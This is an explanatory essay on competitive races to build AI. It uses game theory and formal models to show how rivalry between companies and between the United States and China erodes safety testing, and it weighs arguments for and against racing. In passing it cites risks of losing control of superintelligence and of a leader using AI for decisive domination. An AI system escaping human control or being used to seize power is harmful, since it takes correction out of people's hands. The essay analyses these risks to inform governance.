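# Racing to build AI, and how competition between companies and states erodes safety restraint in civilian life and in war

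## What an AI race is and what counts as restraint

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states believe that being first to build or deploy capable AI brings a large advantage. The companies involved are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the states discussed most often are the United States and China. The main worry is that competitors may skip precautions they would take if they had no rivals.

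Suppose a developer has finished training a model, and its safety staff want two more months to test it because early trials turned up behaviour they can't explain. Then the company hears that a rival will release a comparable model next week. Two months of testing would still find the same faults, and those faults would do the same harm. But besides salaries and some postponed revenue, waiting would now also lose the company the customers who will sign with the rival and the engineers who would rather work for the leader. The managers may well decide to release at once, even if none of them has become more reckless or thinks the risk is any smaller.

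### Races, markets and arms build-ups

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the economists' notion of a technological race, in which several companies work towards the same technology and the first to reach it earns the most. The first-mover prize is the extra gain from arriving first rather than second. It can come from patents and trade secrets, from customers who find it hard to switch, or from an early hold on scarce hardware, data and researchers. Companies often compete without racing in this sense. A bakery that opens a month after its neighbour, for example, loses little more than a month's sales.

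The prize for being first may also be small. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research, know more about the market and face clearer rules. If these advantages outweigh those of being first, speed is worth little and developers have little reason to skip tests. But developers act on the prize they expect, so one that wrongly expects an enormous prize will still race.

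In a patent race, several firms chase the same invention, and the contest ends when the first to secure the patent takes the exclusive rights. An arms race is an open-ended build-up between states, in which each side's new weapons give the other a reason to add more. Britain and Germany, for example, built warships against each other for years before 1914, and no single ship could have ended the competition.

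Researchers disagree about whether an AI race has a finish line. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race needs one. On their definition, an actor races only if its conduct in AI development is driven primarily by the aim of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others, which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They point out that there is no GDP race, because GDP has no goal state. For AI, the goal state they have in mind is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Askell and colleagues regard a definite endpoint as speculative and describe a perpetual research race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other without ever reaching an end.

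Competitors are under more pressure to skip precautions in a race with a single finish. Second place may be worth nothing and the loser gets no other chance, so almost any precaution can seem not worth taking. In a perpetual race, the pressure returns with every release, but a developer that loses one round can recover in the next. The definition at the start covers both kinds of race, since in both the competitors believe that being first brings an advantage.

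### Who competes

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of games simulating the future of AI, distinguishes races between companies alone, races between companies with state backing, and races directly between states. In the games, company races emerged especially when governments gave developers broad autonomy and ignored the risks. States competed directly in a large minority of games, and this often required nationalisation because companies were ahead of governments in research. How often this happened reflects how people play such games and is not a forecast.

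One actor can be in several races at once. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) predicts that the race between the leading AI powers will intensify as the wider rivalry between the United States and China continues.

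Kinds of race differ in who could halt them. The US government can order two competing American developers to test for longer, but no authority can order both the United States and China to do so. A developer that a state has taken over may want the extra two months of testing but have no power to insist on them.

### What restraint costs

From here on, "restraint" means a precaution that requires whoever takes it to give up speed, money or advantage. A developer that repairs a fault its customers were about to complain about has acted sensibly but given nothing up, so the repair reveals little about how it would behave under pressure. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early mathematical treatment of AI races, rests on the same idea, because participants who act safely give up part of their payoff and develop more slowly than those who don't.

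The most expensive form of restraint is not building a system at all. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that declines to build a certain kind of facial recognition because it may undermine civil liberties, and so loses all the revenue from it. Delaying means holding back a system that is ready to sell. Testing takes staff and computing power, and the results tend to call for more testing. Securing a model against theft and subversion costs money and can slow down the developer's own researchers.

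Two further forms of restraint apply once a system is in use. A developer can sell a model to a customer but forbid certain uses, at the risk of losing the contract. It can also insist on keeping a person in charge who is really able to understand what the system is doing, to decide, and to stop it. This makes the system safer but slower to act, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car. Both forms can survive the rush to release a system and still be dropped later, when a customer in a hurry asks for their removal.

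Restraint is different from safety, because a precaution may turn out to be useless and a hurried release may do no harm. Restraint is also compatible with competition. Askell and colleagues note that companies can agree on a level of precaution and still compete as hard as they like on research.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two quite different explanations of why developers who all want more testing can end up with less. Both use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. This can be true even when the outcome is bad for everybody.

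Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to rush, neither knowing what the other will do. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer whose choices label the rows, and the second is its rival's. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs look like this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Rushing | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

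If its rival is careful, a competitor gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If the rival rushes, it gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Mutual rushing is the only Nash equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the game at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker named it the prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects who are questioned separately and each do better by betraying the other.

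Trusting a rival to be careful does not remove a developer's incentive to rush. Let *p* be the probability that the developer gives to its rival being careful. Care is then worth 3*p*, and rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Rushing is worth 1 more at every value of *p*, even when the developer is certain that its rival is careful.

Now change the payoffs slightly, to get an assurance game (other names for it are stag hunt and trust dilemma):

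| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Rushing | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rushing past a careful rival is now worth less than being careful together, because the winner has to live with whatever it has released. The game has two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both rush, and a developer can't gain by switching alone from either one. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* and rushing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, and above that care is worth more.

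The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. Suppose that being careful while a rival rushes is a disaster, worth −8 instead of 0. This is still an assurance game, and both developers still prefer mutual care, but each now needs to be 90% sure that the other will be careful. Fear of losing can prevent cooperation between parties who both want it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example with states. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. Given those beliefs, the United States builds superintelligence, even if it would much prefer that neither country did.

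### Which game is it?

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. *A* is the payoff for arriving first, *B* is the payoff for arriving second, and *x* is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, which they assume is below 0.5. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). But if either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c* from risky AGI. If the gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less than *c*, they are in an assurance game. If *A* − *B* is 10 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 3, so a harm of 2 produces the dilemma and a harm of 4 produces the assurance game. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does best to accelerate too, because it will suffer the harm either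 way and accelerating improves its chance of arriving first.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is clearly an assurance game, given the risks of war, of losing control and of extreme concentration of power at home. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, shows how much this depends on the estimated chance of disaster. Building alone beats a mutual pause only if that chance is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* the badness of disaster. This threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal. Most of the disagreement over which game describes AI is therefore about how likely and how bad a disaster would be.

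The two sides may also be in different games. Suppose one developer thinks disaster very unlikely and has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, while its rival has those of the assurance game. The first developer rushes whatever its rival does, and the rival knows this, so it rushes too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike, which they list as a limitation of their model.

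Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff of racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, on the ground that victory may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking that is right, but in their revised table an actor does equally well by racing or holding back against a careful rival, and does better by racing against one that races, so the slightest doubt about the rival favors racing. They do warn against reading much into the exact numbers. They argue more convincingly that an actor who races makes its opponents more likely to race, an effect they acknowledge the table does not capture.

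### Enforcement or trust

The two games need different remedies. The prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement that changes the payoffs. If rushing in the first table carries a fine of 2, it brings 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a rushing one, so care is now the better choice in both cases. The assurance game needs no punishment, but each side lacks good reason to believe the other. Katzke and Futerman distinguish two ways to provide that reason. A commitment device changes a player's payoffs so that it no longer gains by breaking its word. Verification leaves the payoffs alone and lets each side see what the other is doing. They doubt that any realistic promise between states could outweigh a threat to survival, so they put their hopes in verification.

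A company can also try to offer assurance. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stated in 2018 that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Askell and colleagues cite the pledge as a step against a harmful race. How much reassurance it offers depends on who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close to AGI the rival must be.

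If both sides mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma, they may rush when they have no need to. If a careful side mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, it is left with nothing. When it is unclear which game applies, enforcement would be the safer choice because, as Askell and colleagues observe, every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the assurance game, but some that solve the assurance game do not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

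Real competitors can take more or less precaution, and they may reduce it unintentionally or misread what a rival has done. They also compete repeatedly, so a developer can respond to a rival's haste at the next release. Abraham and colleagues note that even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain cooperation if they don't know which round will be the last. The threat of retaliation weakens if AGI is a single event that ends the game.

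### From racing to war

The case against AI races rests on three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. One is that racing reduces precautions. The tables show how it could, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Another is that states intensify the race, partly because one state's defensive preparations look like a threat to its neighbour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival.

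The narrowest claim is that war removes restraints that hold in civilian life. A company that injures bystanders at home may face lawsuits, angry customers and a regulator. On this view, these pressures lose much of their force when the bystanders are foreigners near a military target. Someone could accept the other claims and still doubt this one, because armies have their own rules about harm to civilians and a commander has little use for a weapon that hits the wrong target.

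## Whether there is a race, and whether it can be won

Most people who want their country to race for advanced AI accept that racing is dangerous, but they think losing would be worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Capable AI brings great military or economic power.
2. Whoever builds it first keeps the lead.
3. Rivals will press on even if we stop.
4. A rival's victory would be worse than the risk that racing adds.

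Someone who accepts all four premises can admit every danger of haste and still conclude that the country should hurry. But each premise needs its own evidence. According to the online essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, people usually argue only about whether a race exists and assume the other three.

### The case for racing

The claim about power has some historical support. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, cites the industrial revolution. In 1790, Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900, Europe produced 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. The historian Hal Brands generalizes from such cases in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (2025), arguing that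 the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules.

Advocates of racing fear that latecomers to AI could not catch up as latecomers to industry could, because AI may speed up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its systems take over most of its research, and that progress then runs ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. If each improvement also speeds up the next one, the gap keeps widening. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. A country that far ahead might learn to find its rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build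 a missile defence without gaps, and so cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent.

The risk of losing control of AI can itself be a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that whoever has a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it for safety. A developer a year ahead can spend six months on extra testing and still finish first, while one level with its rival would fall behind if it took even an extra week.

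Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the competing companies OpenAI and Anthropic, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. If he is right, even a considerable risk of an accident might look acceptable.

### What would count as winning

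In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition is not a race, and they reject racing as a policy. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but countries accumulate military AI capabilities with no fixed endpoint.

The people racing don't agree on the endpoint either. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* complains that no government or company has a clear vision of what winning looks like. When David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, he said that winning meant the world running on American technology, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is market share, which a country can gain one year and lose the next, whereas Aschenbrenner has a much more final victory in mind.

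Arbel and Tokson think a lasting military victory would require the winner to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They add that politicians who want this should say so in public. Aschenbrenner's plan comes fairly close, since he wants Washington to use its lead to oversee an international safety regime. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, he seems to assume that China will not attack while the United States pulls ahead, and that Washington can then intimidate Beijing, or disarm and overthrow its government, at an acceptable cost.

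A race to superintelligence could be won, but only if the leader can use its technical lead to coerce its rivals before they catch up. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson also point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, which makes them hard to disrupt with cyberattacks.

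But even a temporary lead can matter. Arbel and Tokson concede that military research can give a temporary battlefield advantage. An advantage of a few months could decide a war fought during those months. They argue more convincingly against the idea of a single decisive victory than against the idea that being ahead is useful.

### How long leads last

Their best evidence is how quickly AI knowledge spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked at scale, and they redirected their efforts towards it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model.

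Leaders have also lost ground by publishing their research. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Competitors can also learn from a finished model through distillation, which is training another model on its outputs. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's account that three Chinese developers ran distillation campaigns involving over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

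The average gaps have also been short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023. A few months earlier, it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the frontier.

These figures may understate how long a determined leader could stay ahead, because they compare models that developers have released. R1 came out four months after o1, but OpenAI must have had the method working before it released o1. A developer that kept its best system for internal research would give rivals less to copy and no public proof that the method works. Arbel and Tokson reply that rivals would turn to espionage, and that models in private companies' networked data centres are easier to steal than nuclear secrets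 in classified facilities.

They also discuss two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest features on advanced chips. They argue that in both, the leader's advantage rests on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how that nobody can learn from a paper. AI methods, by contrast, spread through publications, public access to models and researchers who change employers.

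But AI also depends on hardware, and manufacturers use lithography to make the chips that train frontier models. A rival may learn a new method in four months and still lack the machines to use it at the same scale. Arbel and Tokson suggest that o1 gave Chinese developers an opening by making algorithms matter more. If AI takes over AI research, though, the number of chips a country has will limit how many artificial researchers it can run at once, so a lead in chips could become a lead in methods.

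They also doubt that AI research would keep accelerating, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns. They expect limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to hold the leader back until rivals catch up. In the earlier example, a rival that follows the same path stays six months behind however fast the leader moves, but the gap in capability grows if progress keeps speeding up and shrinks if it slows down. How long a lead would last therefore depends on whether AI research keeps accelerating, which nobody can yet predict with much confidence.

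Companies have less reason than states to expect a permanent advantage from winning. Each new user makes a telephone or social media network more useful to the others, so the biggest provider is hard to dislodge. AI models have few such network effects, and many customers switch between them on price and convenience. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge good arguments on both sides about whether any developer will gain a lasting advantage, but note that the leading developers change places every month or so.

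A short lead also limits how much time a leader has for safety work. If the nearest rival is seven months behind, the leader Aschenbrenner describes has at most seven months. An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company, perhaps only weeks behind. The leading company can't use the country's lead over China to test for longer unless its domestic competitors wait too, which would require an agreement between them or a government order.

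### Why Scharre rejects "arms race"

Scharre accepts that countries may be in a technology race to adopt AI across their economies, but he objects to calling the military competition an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more nations increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Ordinary growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. One estimate put US military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military can best absorb the technology.

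A small share can still grow quickly. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, about 31% a year. This doesn't meet Wallace's test, which concerns total military spending, but such growth is far from routine. The $800 million and the $5 billion clearly count different things, which supports Scharre's warning that AI spending is hard to measure.

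Military budgets may also be the wrong measure, because private companies do most of the investing. Scharre answers that including private spending raises the total but makes the competition less of an *arms* race, since little of the money goes on weapons. He compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* takes the same view and adds that having advanced AI does not guarantee strategic advantage.

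Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and they respond in kind. He still worries that wars could move too fast for people to control, and that armies could deploy AI before testing it properly. But he also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming can sometimes be rational even when rivals will arm in response.

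### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China is competing in AI, but it may not be trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concludes that the story of such an effort is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

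China's conduct gives him some support. Its AI policy focuses on using AI across the economy, and Transformer reports that China has made no concerted effort to pool its computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. The funding gap is also large. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

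One reasonable reply is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Another is that China may be spending less because it has fewer advanced chips and less capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories in that position. A country short of chips would behave much the same whether or not it wanted superintelligence, so China's present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips. Chinese leaders also deliberate in secret, and their priorities could change before outsiders noticed.

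The premise that rivals will press on therefore combines two claims, one much more certain than the other. China will almost certainly keep developing AI whatever the United States does, but it is much less clear that China would race for superintelligence if American companies stopped. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about who is racing now, the US government has legal authority over most of the competitors.

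### Weighing a rival's victory against disaster

The last premise compares the danger of an AI disaster with the danger of a rival's victory. Suppose racing raises the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, and a rival's victory would be half as bad as a disaster. Racing is then worthwhile only if it cuts the rival's chance of winning by more than 10 points. If the rival's victory would be a tenth as bad, racing would have to cut that chance by more than 50 points.

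Politicians seldom give such numbers. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intend. He may be right about some military systems, but an official who says this has to show how much danger moving faster would add and how much it would remove.

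The harm from a rival's victory also depends on how long its lead would last. A permanent lead could plausibly result in permanent tyranny, but a lead that disappears within a year is much less likely to. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* thinks China's best chance lies in automating industry. That could shift power towards China, but the commenter expects it to be less decisive than a takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence.

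Winning has dangers for the winner too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. A rival that expected to lose everything might also attack before the leader finished, although the paper gives reasons to doubt this. One is that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that seems harmless. Someone who thinks AI will be decisive enough to justify racing should take these dangers more seriously than someone who expects ordinary economic gains.

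### Races that begin with a belief

A competitor can start racing even when the rival it fears is not racing. Suppose two countries are in an assurance game, where each will be careful only if it is at least 90% sure the other will be, and both start at 95%. A false report that the first country is racing then lowers the second's confidence to 85%, so the second starts to rush. The first sees this, loses confidence too, and also rushes, which makes the report true.

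Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued early on, in 2018, that talk of an AI race creates risks of its own, in addition to those of a real race, as summarised in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019). Scharre made a similar argument in a 2019 article summarised by his think tank, CNAS (2019). He wrote that each country was in less danger from falling behind than from the perception of a race, which would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

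Urgency can reduce testing even when no rival is close. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to meet a schedule, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

Governments may give up rules for the same reason. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. American talk of racing can also weaken the people in China who want more caution. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House published a plan to win the AI race, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety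 measures. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a loop in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance and Chinese advances then lead Washington to go faster. The magazine has an obvious interest in criticising American restrictions, but Arbel and Tokson reach much the same conclusion.

### The missile gap

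The clearest historical example comes from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of these missiles within a few years, far more than the United States. The analysts had little evidence of what Soviet factories were producing, so they relied partly on estimates of what the factories could produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 campaign for president.

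By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Even that was probably too high, and the United States was ahead. But Kennedy had already expanded the American missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and hundreds of other missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union roughly matched the American number of land-based missiles by the end of the decade.

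The Soviet threat was real, and the two countries would probably have competed even if the Americans had not wrongly believed they were behind. The Americans found it easier to correct that estimate than to reverse the build-up it had helped to justify. Governments today may find it hard even to correct their estimates of a rival's AI, since a satellite can photograph a missile site or a data centre but can't show how capable a model is.

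In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace, according to a *New Yorker* report recounted by Transformer. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

### Three questions that people merge

The competition to build AI is real, mainly between American companies but also between the United States and China. Being first brings some advantage in winning customers, in shaping standards and perhaps on the battlefield. The evidence that this advantage lasts is much weaker, and it rests mainly on the possibility that AI will speed up AI research or that a lead in chips will hold.

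Sacks said R1 proved that the AI race was very competitive, and that Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's executive order on AI. R1 is good evidence of competition, but competition alone doesn't show that revoking the order was right. R1 appeared four months after the model it rivalled, which is also evidence that a lead in AI can be short, and a short lead is a poor reason to give up safety rules.

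## Why racers cut safety, in formal models and in an experiment

In the two-by-two games, a developer can only be careful or rush, but real developers can test for two months, a week or an afternoon. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) therefore lets each competitor choose how much precaution to take. Its model is simple enough to solve by hand, and several later models extend it or drop one of its assumptions.

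### How much safety a team gives up

Suppose *n* teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

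The number μ measures how much skill counts compared with haste. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 2, skill puts the best possible team ahead of the worst by twice that much. If μ is close to 0, the teams are practically equal in skill, and the team that takes the least care wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

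In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. All the teams in this case are in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

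To find that *s*, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut has a benefit and a cost:

- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. (The more widely capabilities are spread, the fewer close finishes there are for a small cut to turn.) Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* to the team, but only if the AI works, which has probability *s*. The benefit is therefore ε × *se*/μ.
- If the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*.

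The team keeps cutting as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, and stops where the two are equal:

*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose five teams compete, with μ = 2 and *e* = 1. At full safety, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε gains 0.5ε and loses 0.2ε, so every team cuts. The gain shrinks as the safety level *s* falls, because winning is worth less when the AI is more likely to fail. At *s* = 0.4 the gain and the loss are both 0.2ε, so the teams stop cutting. The winner then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others' reductions.

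With two teams, the benefit and the expected harm of a cut from full safety are both 0.5ε, so neither team cuts anything. Adding a third team lowers safety to 2/3 and raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 33%. Extra teams reduce the expected harm of a cut without changing its benefit. A team in a field of five expects to lose four times out of five, and its own carelessness does no harm when it loses. So each team has less reason to take precautions as the number of teams grows, even though one of them is certain to win.

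### What teams know about each other

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In equilibrium the most capable team wins, and a team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is smaller.

With two teams and *e* = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability. A weak team wins only if its rival is weaker still, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting safety would mostly endanger its own success. If μ is 2, the more capable team has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

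If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ to overtake it, so its expected payoff from winning is roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *es* is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without being overtaken. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions.

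The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.672 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In the top row, the teams, the prize and the technology stay the same, so information alone raises the risk from 0 to 5/12. Adding three teams raises the risk in every column, most of all where teams have no information. With five teams, information adds only about 7 percentage points because the risk is already high without it. Halving enmity cuts the risk by almost half when teams have some information, because they then mind losing to a rival less.

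Not all of these patterns hold for other values of μ. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% if μ is 2, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% if μ is 5. When capability counts for that much, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own.

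### When a small lead decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Research is seldom so predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the team that is behind some chance of winning. If two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, each equal to capability minus safety, the first wins with probability

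*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* now stands for the mathematical constant 2.718… and *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 1, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52.5% of the time, so luck settles nearly everything. If *m* is 50, the same lead wins more than 99% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, since each precaution a state drops adds more to its chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether two states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they cut safety sharply. The danger from close rivals is the larger effect in a very decisive race, which makes public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than private knowledge, while in a less decisive race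 public knowledge is safer.

Better knowledge of Germany's progress might have made the race for the atomic bomb safer. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government put development ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

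How decisive the AI race is depends on where progress comes from. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology iterates on an existing one, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. If developers progress mostly by applying known methods with more chips, whoever has slightly more chips will usually win, and the warning about public knowledge applies. That warning is much weaker if progress depends on new ideas.

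They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Several frontier developers have powerful systems in use at the same time, and a system that came second can still do harm. The larger the loser's share of the total danger, the riskier the race. This is a public-good problem, where people benefit from something whether or not they helped provide it. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so it takes fewer.

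### Racing at a loss

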